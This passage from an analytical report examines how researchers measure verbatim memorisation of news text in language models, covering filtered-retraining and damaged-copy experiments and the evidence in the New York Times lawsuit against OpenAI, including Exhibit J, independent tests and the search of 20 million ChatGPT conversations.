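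They then removed these 50-token passages and trained a new model from scratch. The weakest filter deleted a stretch of training text only if it matched a whole passage. Stronger filters deleted any 50-token stretch that shared 20, 10 or 5 consecutive tokens with a passage. The 5-token filter removed about 31% of the training text, and the 10-token filter removed 1.6%. The table gives the share of the removed passages that the new model still completed word for word.

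| Parameters | Passages removed | Whole passage | 20 tokens | 10 tokens | 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 304 million | 76,648 | 47.9% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| 774 million | 116,270 | 40.1% | 9.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 1.6 billion | 151,598 | 40.1% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 175,813 | 40.7% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

Removing exact copies therefore left about 40% of the completions intact. That is a share of the passages the first model had already memorised, so it does not mean that a model can write 40% of unseen text. The selected passages also tend to be predictable, because web pages often open with boilerplate and a 25-token reference is half the usual length.

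After the exact filter, the surviving passages include the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, dictionary notices, and an advertisement offering to write an essay on any topic. After the stronger five-token filter, they are mostly alphabets, multiplication tables, rows of dashes and other patterns that are easy to continue. A numbered list of US presidents with their terms of office also survives this filter, but a model can put that together from facts it learned elsewhere.

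Liu and colleagues searched the training data for text resembling six of the survivors and found near-duplicates of all six. They report no case of creative generalisation, their term for a model producing the wording without similar text or an obvious pattern to follow. None of the published examples resembles an original news report.

### Training on damaged copies

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to make models produce a text that their training data never contained whole. They trained existing Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, a little further on up to 2,000 damaged versions of a single target text. The targets were each about 1,000 characters long and included an excerpt from a New York Times article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, a social media post, and a Google blog post about a quantum chip. All were too recent for Gemma 2 to have trained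 on them, and almost certainly too recent for Qwen2.5.

The damage took three forms. One method cut the text into overlapping pieces and surrounded each with random tokens. Another replaced tokens at regular intervals with random ones, at different positions in each version. The third randomly switched letters between capitals and lower case, which changes nearly all the tokens but leaves the words readable to a person.

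Replacing tokens did little to stop the models from memorising text. Even the smallest Qwen model could reproduce the social media post word for word after training on versions in which every second token was random. No version contained two correct tokens in a row, but together the versions contained every token in its correct position. Models could generally also memorise text from versions with random capitals, and larger models did better than small ones.

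Cutting the text into pieces worked much less well. On the New York Times excerpt, most models failed with pieces of 25 tokens, and only some succeeded with pieces of 100. A 100-token piece is twice the usual 50-token threshold for copying, so an ordinary search of the training data would have found the article. The experiment on real news is therefore the weakest evidence of the three that a model can reproduce an article it was trained on only in fragments.

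This shows that a search for shared strings cannot prove that a text was absent from training. It does not show that a model can produce an article unaided, because whoever prepared the damaged copies needed the complete article to make them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and report that they did not manage to produce the effect with natural text. News articles do appear in mildly damaged forms, such as excerpts, headlines in capitals and faulty transcriptions, but an article rarely circulates in hundreds of them.

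### How far the near-duplicate objection reaches

Cooper and colleagues count a text as seen if the training data contains anything within a chosen number of edits of it. They object that near-copies remained in the text Liu and colleagues treated as unseen.

The objection holds for the exact filter, which produced the 40% figure, but not for the strongest filter, which removes five-token matches. Suppose a near-duplicate differs from a 50-token passage by five edits, the allowance that Cooper and colleagues use for near-verbatim copies. Five edits leave at least 45 matching tokens in at most six stretches, so one stretch must be at least eight tokens long. The five-token filter therefore removes every such copy. After that filter, the model still completed about 1% of the passages exactly, although by any reasonable definition it had not trained on them.

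The texts that a model still completes after they are removed from training, such as alphabets and multiplication tables, are so predictable that a matched comparison with others of the same kind would not support a claim of memorisation. They give no reason to doubt that a 50-token match on ordinary reporting is evidence of memorisation.

Templated texts are harder to classify as seen or unseen. The exact filter did not remove the essay advertisement because the training data held the same advertisement with other titles. The title appears twice in the advertisement, so two versions can easily differ by more than five tokens and count as separate texts under a five-edit rule. The model has plainly memorised the advertisement's wording, but not necessarily this version. Whether the passage counts as seen depends on how many edits the tester allows, and neither side offers a principled way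 to choose that number.

For a newspaper, the exact filter is the realistic comparison. If a developer deletes one publisher's pages, trimmed reprints of the same agency reports on other sites stay in the data, and the retrained model may still reproduce them. The model would have memorised that text, but not from the publisher's own copy.

### A recent measurement on code

*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much apparent memorisation can disappear in a comparison of this kind. Its rates do not carry over to news, because code has more fixed forms. The experiment compared two versions of OLMo 3 32B. The target had gone through midtraining, a late stage of training on a smaller selection of data, and the reference was saved before it. Both received the opening lines of functions from the midtraining data and completed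 them by greedy decoding. A completion counted as near-verbatim if its BLEU score was 0.75 or more.

Of 5,000 Python functions from one part of that data, the target reproduced 1.6% and the reference 1.2%. The target reproduced only 0.5% that the reference did not, so about two thirds of the target's matches did not depend on midtraining. Across the programming languages and models tested, the share that only the target reproduced was between 0.3% and 1.0%. The reference reproduced 4.3% of Rust functions.

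The missing two thirds need not all be guesswork, because the reference model may have trained on near-identical code at an earlier stage. Meeus and colleagues also warn that the 0.5% may overstate memorisation, because midtraining included much other code that could have made the target model better at programming. The comparison measures the effect of one whole stage of training, which only approximates the effect of training on the tested functions.

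They also ran the generated functions to see whether they behaved like the originals. Between 1.0% and 3.4% did so in the target model but not in the reference model, while sharing too little wording with the originals to count as near-verbatim. A model could similarly give a news article's content in other words, and a completion test would miss it.

### Kinds of continuation to keep apart

Four kinds of continuation can follow the opening of a news article, and retraining would affect them differently.

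| Kind of continuation | Retrained without this article | Retrained without any copy or near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of one article | Match disappears | Match disappears |
| Recall of a widely repeated phrase | Match remains | Match disappears |
| Filled-in template | Most of the match remains | Most of the match remains |
| New but plausible report | No long match to lose | No long match to lose |

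A publisher usually wants to prove that a model recalls one particular article. Such recall is probably rare in models of up to 7 billion parameters when the story was printed only once. A model can recite some passages word for word without having trained on the page under test, because they also appear on other pages. These include quotations, official names, agency paragraphs and the company descriptions that end every report on a firm.

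A filled-in template can look like recall of one article because most of its words are correct. Examples are the stock-options notices in RealNews and the Nikkei stock-market sentence that was completed with the wrong sum. Removing the article from the training data would hardly change such a continuation, since the model would still learn the wording from other reports of the same kind. The details come from the prefix or are typical values that may be wrong.

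A plausible report that the model has made up shares only short phrases with the real one. The model keeps to the topic and the newspaper's style but invents the quotations, figures or outcome. AMALIA, for example, continued a real complaint about schools with a made-up remark. A completion test correctly records no memorisation in such cases.

One continuation can mix memorised and invented text, such as a memorised quotation inside an invented report, so a tester has to judge each stretch separately. The strongest evidence of memorisation is correct details that are absent from the prefix and hard to guess, such as an unusual name or an exact sum. A control model trained without the article would seldom produce these details, though it would often produce the ordinary words around them.

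## The New York Times exhibit and the evidence from chat logs

The best-known evidence that a language model has memorised news comes from the lawsuit that the New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. It concerns GPT-4, whose training text outsiders can't search and which only OpenAI could retrain without a particular newspaper's articles. The first evidence was a set of completions that the New York Times had collected. Independent researchers then tested the same articles, and both sides' experts have since run further experiments and searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations.

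### One hundred examples

In its complaint, The New York Times (2023) alleged that OpenAI's and Microsoft's tools can recite its articles verbatim, and cited Exhibit J as evidence. The exhibit is titled "One Hundred Examples of GPT-4 Memorizing Content from The New York Times", according to the blog post *How did the New York Times figure out the glitch in GPT-4* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2023). For each example, the Times gave GPT-4 a short piece of an article and compared the output with the original. In a passage of the complaint that HackerNoon reprints, the newspaper argues that GPT-4 holds copies of Times articles in its parameters and will output large parts of them nearly word for word.

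*Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* describes the exhibit's matches as near-exact and about 2,000 characters long (more than 300 words). Matches of that length do not occur by chance. The paper also notes that the exhibit relies on the longest common subsequence, which allows gaps. This matters little for a near-exact copy, but it can make a loose paraphrase look much closer to the original than it is.

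The exhibit omits much of what a tester would need to repeat the test. The researchers could not tell whether the Times had given GPT-4 other instructions along with the text, or how much randomness it had allowed in the sampling. The exhibit also omits how many articles the newspaper tried, how many attempts failed and how it chose the hundred. The examples are therefore evidence about those hundred articles, but they can't be used to estimate a rate for the newspaper as a whole. The Times now claims infringement of 6,030,928 articles, according to court papers reported by PPC Land, a trade news site for online marketing.

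### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI replied in January 2024 with a blog post saying that the newspaper was "not telling the full story", as Metz (2024) reported. The post called such recitation a rare bug. In its motion to dismiss part of the case, quoted in Techdirt's *OpenAI's Motion To Dismiss Highlights Just How Weak NYT's Copyright Case* (2024), OpenAI alleged that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the passages. It also alleged that the newspaper had fed the model portions of the articles it wanted it to reproduce, and that nearly all the passages already appeared on several public websites.

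The Times answered in March 2024 that prompting with the first few words or sentences of an article had been enough to elicit its text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024).

The number of attempts matters less to whether GPT-4 memorised the articles than OpenAI implies. Hayes and colleagues found that a model almost never produced 50 tokens of unseen email text, even with 50,000 tries per passage. Tens of thousands of attempts would not produce a hundred near-exact matches of 300 words unless GPT-4 had stored the text. Needing that many attempts would show that such matches are hard to obtain, and that the hundred articles are probably among the easiest to reproduce.

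Every prefix-completion test supplies part of the article, so doing so is not a flaw in itself. Techdirt argues that the Times narrowed the possible answers until a near copy was about the only one left. If so, the same kind of prompt should also make GPT-4 closely reproduce articles it has never seen, which can be tested.

The objection that other public sites carried copies of the articles is stronger. Repeated text is easier to memorise, so GPT-4 may have learned the wording from those sites. The exhibit would still show that the model stored a Times reporter's sentences, but not where the training copies came from.

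### An independent test of the exhibit

*Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* compared 99 of the exhibit's articles with 100 arbitrary older Times articles, which were probably in the training data, and 90 Times articles published after the models' training had ended. The researchers removed titles and captions and tested chat models available in 2024 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral.

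A chat model does not simply continue a text, so the researchers had to prompt it to do so, and they tried three settings. Only the third gave the model the article's opening, so the first two are not prefix-completion tests. The table gives GPT-4's averages in characters, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column gives the share of answers the researchers excluded, mostly because GPT-4 refused or a filter blocked the text.

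| Setting | Articles | Longest common substring | Longest common subsequence | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lawsuit | 65.3 (44.1) | 1,729 (384) | 53% |
| 1 | Other older | 33.1 (23.6) | 1,350 (352) | 3% |
| 1 | New | 29.0 (13.8) | 1,286 (379) | 1% |
| 2 | Lawsuit | 56.2 (32.7) | 1,764 (595) | 52% |
| 2 | Other older | 33.0 (24.4) | 1,336 (364) | 3% |
| 2 | New | 27.7 (12.3) | 1,318 (338) | 1% |
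| 3 | Lawsuit | 69.5 (40.5) | 491 (565) | 69% |
| 3 | Other older | 30.9 (19.5) | 859 (783) | 4% |
| 3 | New | 26.9 (10.4) | 1,045 (593) | 0% |

The results for the new articles count against Techdirt's point. If the prompts alone had produced the wording, GPT-4 would have matched the new articles as closely as the lawsuit ones, but its longest match with a new article averaged only 27 to 29 characters, about five words.

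In the first setting, the average match for the lawsuit articles was 32 characters longer than for the other older articles. Judging by the published averages and spreads, that gap is nearly five times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The average match for the other older articles was only four characters longer than for the new ones, a gap of about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance. The test therefore gives good evidence that GPT-4 had memorised some of the lawsuit articles, but very little that it had memorised an arbitrary Times article.

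The matches for the arbitrary articles varied much more than those for the new articles, with a standard deviation of 24 characters against 14. This would be expected if GPT-4 had memorised a few of the arbitrary articles and none of the rest, though the paper does not list the individual scores.

Even for the lawsuit articles, the matches were much shorter than those in the exhibit, averaging 65 characters, or about 11 words. The usual threshold for copying is 50 tokens, about 127 characters, and a match one standard deviation above the average would still fall below it.

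### Why the long matches did not come back

The researchers could not reproduce the exhibit's 2,000-character matches. They suggest that OpenAI had changed its models since the lawsuit, that the published exhibit omits part of the procedure, or that the Times used random sampling. They ran their tests at least half a year after the complaint, when OpenAI had a reason to suppress this kind of output and a filter that did so. Nobody outside the lawsuit has therefore confirmed the longest matches on the original version of GPT-4, but the failure is not evidence that the Times misreported its results.

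The filter also distorts the averages. The researchers excluded 53% of the answers on lawsuit articles in the first setting, leaving about 47 of the 99, and 69% in the third, leaving about 31. The filter blocks long verbatim passages, so the excluded answers probably included the longest matches. If matches in the excluded answers had averaged 200 characters, for example, the first setting's average for all 99 articles would have been about 137 characters instead of 65.

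The researchers excluded over half of GPT-4's answers on lawsuit articles, but at most 4% in either other group. They take this as a further sign that the Times had picked articles that GPT-4 recites unusually easily. A filter hit means that the model had begun to write out text that OpenAI wanted to block. But the published GPT-4 figures do not separate filter hits from refusals, and a refusal may reflect training on the exhibit itself. The researchers also found that the filter let through a Times article and blocked passages from a documentary film that no Times article had quoted.

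With Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, exclusions had little to do with memory. In the first setting, the researchers dropped 73% of its answers on lawsuit articles, 83% on other older articles and 66% on new ones. The model had never seen the new articles, so the high exclusion rate for them shows that it was refusing the request regardless of what it remembered.

### The measure that reverses the order

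The two measures contradict each other in the third setting, which is closest to the exhibit. The lawsuit articles rank first by longest common substring, with 70 characters against 27 for the new articles. By longest common subsequence they rank last, with 491 characters, and the new articles rank first, with 1,045. GPT-4 had never read the new articles, so the second result cannot be taken as a measure of how well it knew them.

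The subsequence includes more chance matches as the texts get longer. The expected continuations varied in length here, and the answers left after filtering may well have been short. For the lawsuit articles, the standard deviation is larger than the average, so some answers shared a great deal with the article and many shared almost nothing. A newspaper that used the exhibit's measure on these answers could conclude that GPT-4 had memorised nothing.

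### Prefix length and model size

The researchers tried prefixes of 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 tokens. Earlier studies of base models had found that longer prefixes bring out more memorised text. In this study, the longest common substring peaked at a prefix length of around 150 tokens, somewhere between the 100-token and 200-token tests, and then fell. Filtering could explain part of the fall for GPT-4 and Claude, if longer prefixes led to more blocked answers, but the paper reports a peak for each model. A longer prefix also leaves less of the article to recite.

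A tester who used only 400-token prefixes would thus have underestimated the match. For chat models, it is safer to try several prefix lengths on both the lawsuit articles and the new ones, and to report all the results.

Across the four companies, matches on lawsuit articles grew faster than model size, with the sharpest increase above 100 billion parameters. Matches on the other older articles grew roughly in proportion to size, and matches on new articles did not grow. This fits the results from open models, where size and repetition both increase recall. The smallest models are poor evidence, however, because some of them replied with a short acknowledgement instead of doing the task, and this scores as no memorisation.

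OpenAI's models had the lowest memorisation scores of the four families. Claude 3 Opus had longer matches on the arbitrary older articles than GPT-4 had at its peak. The researchers attribute OpenAI's low scores to its aggressive filtering. The ranking therefore compares the products customers could use in 2024, and the underlying models may rank differently.

### Twenty million conversations

OpenAI later reported, in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on September 4, that its expert had searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim reproductions, or 0.00012%. By then, other publishers had joined the Times, and OpenAI gave their experts' rates too. The table converts each rate into a number of conversations.

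| Whose expert | Share of conversations | Equivalent per 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 24 |
| The Times and the Daily News group | 0.00011% | 22 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 4 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 1.6 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.4 |

The publishers' rates add up to about 28 per 20 million, close to OpenAI's 24, so the experts hardly disagree about the count. The longest passages OpenAI reports from the logs are 29 and 43 words. These are whole sentences, and the longer one would probably pass the 50-token threshold, but both are much shorter than the 300 words in the exhibit.

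PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks AI copyright filings, shows that OpenAI repeated the 24-in-20-million figure in its October 23 brief.

### Frequency in use and ability to recite

A count of this kind measures how often people receive a memorised article, while a prefix-completion test measures what the model can reproduce. The link between them is roughly

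share of conversations with a recited article = share in which the user's prompt could bring one out × chance that the model then recites it × chance that the filter lets it through

A prefix test estimates the middle term. The first term depends on how people use ChatGPT, and most of them don't type in the opening of an old news report. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 contains such a prompt and that the model recites the article one time in ten. A sample of 20 million conversations would then contain 200 such prompts and 20 recitations. It would also contain 20 recitations if one conversation in 10,000 contained such a prompt and the model recited the article one time in a hundred, so the number of recitations in the logs can't distinguish these cases, although the model's recall differs tenfold.

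OpenAI's expert ran prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no verbatim reproduction in more than 68,000 outputs. He also used much more forceful prompting on 19 articles, one from each of the publishers' 19 outlets, and recovered an average of 2.3% of their text after more than 9,400 prompts.

The experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts, as well as non-public models and settings that ordinary ChatGPT does not offer. OpenAI says they recovered part of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' articles, and on average under 4.4% of the text of each. OpenAI presents this as a failure despite extreme effort.

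But these percentages apply to an archive that the publishers together put at 10.8 million works, and 2.6% of that would be about 280,000 articles. At a rate near 2.6%, about 18 of the 710 randomly chosen articles should also have been partly recoverable, but none were. The comparison is loose, since the experts may have applied different standards and tested different models, but it suggests that ordinary requests, like the random prompts given to GPT-Neo, fail to extract most of the stored text.

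The experts' 2.6% is also a fairer estimate of GPT-4-era recall than the exhibit, which uses a hundred hand-picked examples. However, its denominator may include articles the model never trained on and so can't have memorised. According to OpenAI, as reported by PPC Land, the publishers' own experts trace only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works to the training data. Among those, the recoverable share would be higher, perhaps between 4% and 5%.

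Low frequency in percentage terms can still mean many copies. At OpenAI's rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 verbatim reproductions.

A match in a log also does not show that the model recalled the passage. ChatGPT can fetch web pages while it answers, and did so in some of the 20 million conversations, so a verbatim passage may come from a page it had just fetched or from an article the user pasted into the chat. In a separate review, OpenAI's expert examined 68 alleged reproductions from 108 million conversations and concluded that a user would have recognised the source in 63 of them. Some of these may well be fetched or pasted text. A study of memorisation has to exclude such copies, although all of them may matter to a court.

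How often a model recites articles matters for fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, whether the copying harms the market for the original. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* suggests that rare recitation could help OpenAI on this point, but notes that courts usually consider what would happen if the use became widespread, which favours the publishers.

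### The publishers' objections to the logs

The publishers dispute whether the 20 million conversations represent what ChatGPT has written. On July 9, 2026, they asked for sanctions against OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of consumer conversations after the lawsuit began, compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them, and destroyed nearly all logs from its API, which programmers use to access the models. They say the deletions continued after the court ordered OpenAI on May 13, 2025 to preserve the data.

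The API logs would be the most relevant to a prefix test, because a program that feeds article openings to GPT-4 would use the API and so would not appear in the consumer chat logs. The publishers say that OpenAI searched its API logs for the exhibit's examples soon after the complaint. OpenAI probably got its figure of tens of thousands of attempts from that search, though the details are redacted in the filing.

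The sample itself changed too. The publishers say that OpenAI replaced about 10% of the conversations they had selected, some because it had deleted them and 731,402 because of a processing error. They argue that the changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages. (The two groups they itemise come to slightly under 9%.)

The replacements could not have made reproductions common. Even if the missing 10% had contained them at ten times the rate of the rest, the total would have risen from 24 to a little under 50. The larger unknown is the billions of conversations that OpenAI had deleted earlier, many at users' own request or under settings that keep no history. People who recover paywalled articles might prefer such settings, but no published evidence shows that they do.

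Redaction could distort the count more directly. OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025 with 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 for each of the 20 million conversations, and the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, called it unusable. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026, but the publishers say it still hides their names and web domains, among much else. News reports contain many names, and a redacted name splits an exact match in two. An expert who searched that version for verbatim text could miss some reproductions and underestimate the length of others.

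OpenAI's filter may also have removed copied text before users saw it. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before the company introduced the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The 68 alleged reproductions came from these logs and the sample, which total 108 million. That is about one in 1.6 million, a lower rate than in the sample, which suggests that the filter was not the main reason for the low count. However, many of the older conversations probably ran on GPT-3.5, which recited much less than GPT-4 in the 2024 study, and the two sides may not have searched every set in the same way.

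OpenAI rejects the accusations. In its answer of August 14, it said the publishers had built their motion on routine practice in a hard-fought case and had mischaracterised events (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). It also accused them of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*). OpenAI had earlier resisted handing over the full sample on privacy grounds. In that dispute, OpenAI (2025) told the court that the publishers themselves thought only 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200, might support their claim of verbatim copying. In a letter, the publishers' lawyers called the privacy concern a pretext (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

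### The case in late 2026

The lawsuit now combines the Times's case with those of the Daily News group, Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers each asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on points where the facts are not in real dispute. The US government had sided with OpenAI the day before, as AFP's *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026) reported.

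Much of the publishers' motion concerns copying during training. To show that an article was in the training data, the Times and the Daily News group require that 80% of its three-word sequences appear in OpenAI's copy and that the two texts share a run of 16 words, after removing quotations. The rule avoids counting shared quotations as copying, but it doesn't measure whether the models can reproduce the article.

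PPC Land reports that the publishers sought judgment on copied outputs only against Microsoft. They consider the same claim against OpenAI premature until the court decides the sanctions motion. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations for any purpose, and to find that complete logs would have shown substantial and systematic reproduction of their articles. If the court agrees, OpenAI could no longer use the 24-in-20-million figure, and a jury would have to accept the finding about the complete logs even though no one had measured how much reproduction they contained.

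On October 23, both sides filed their oppositions. The publishers argued that neither training on their articles nor fetching them live is fair use, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). On November 2, Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported that the parties were still waiting for Stein's ruling.
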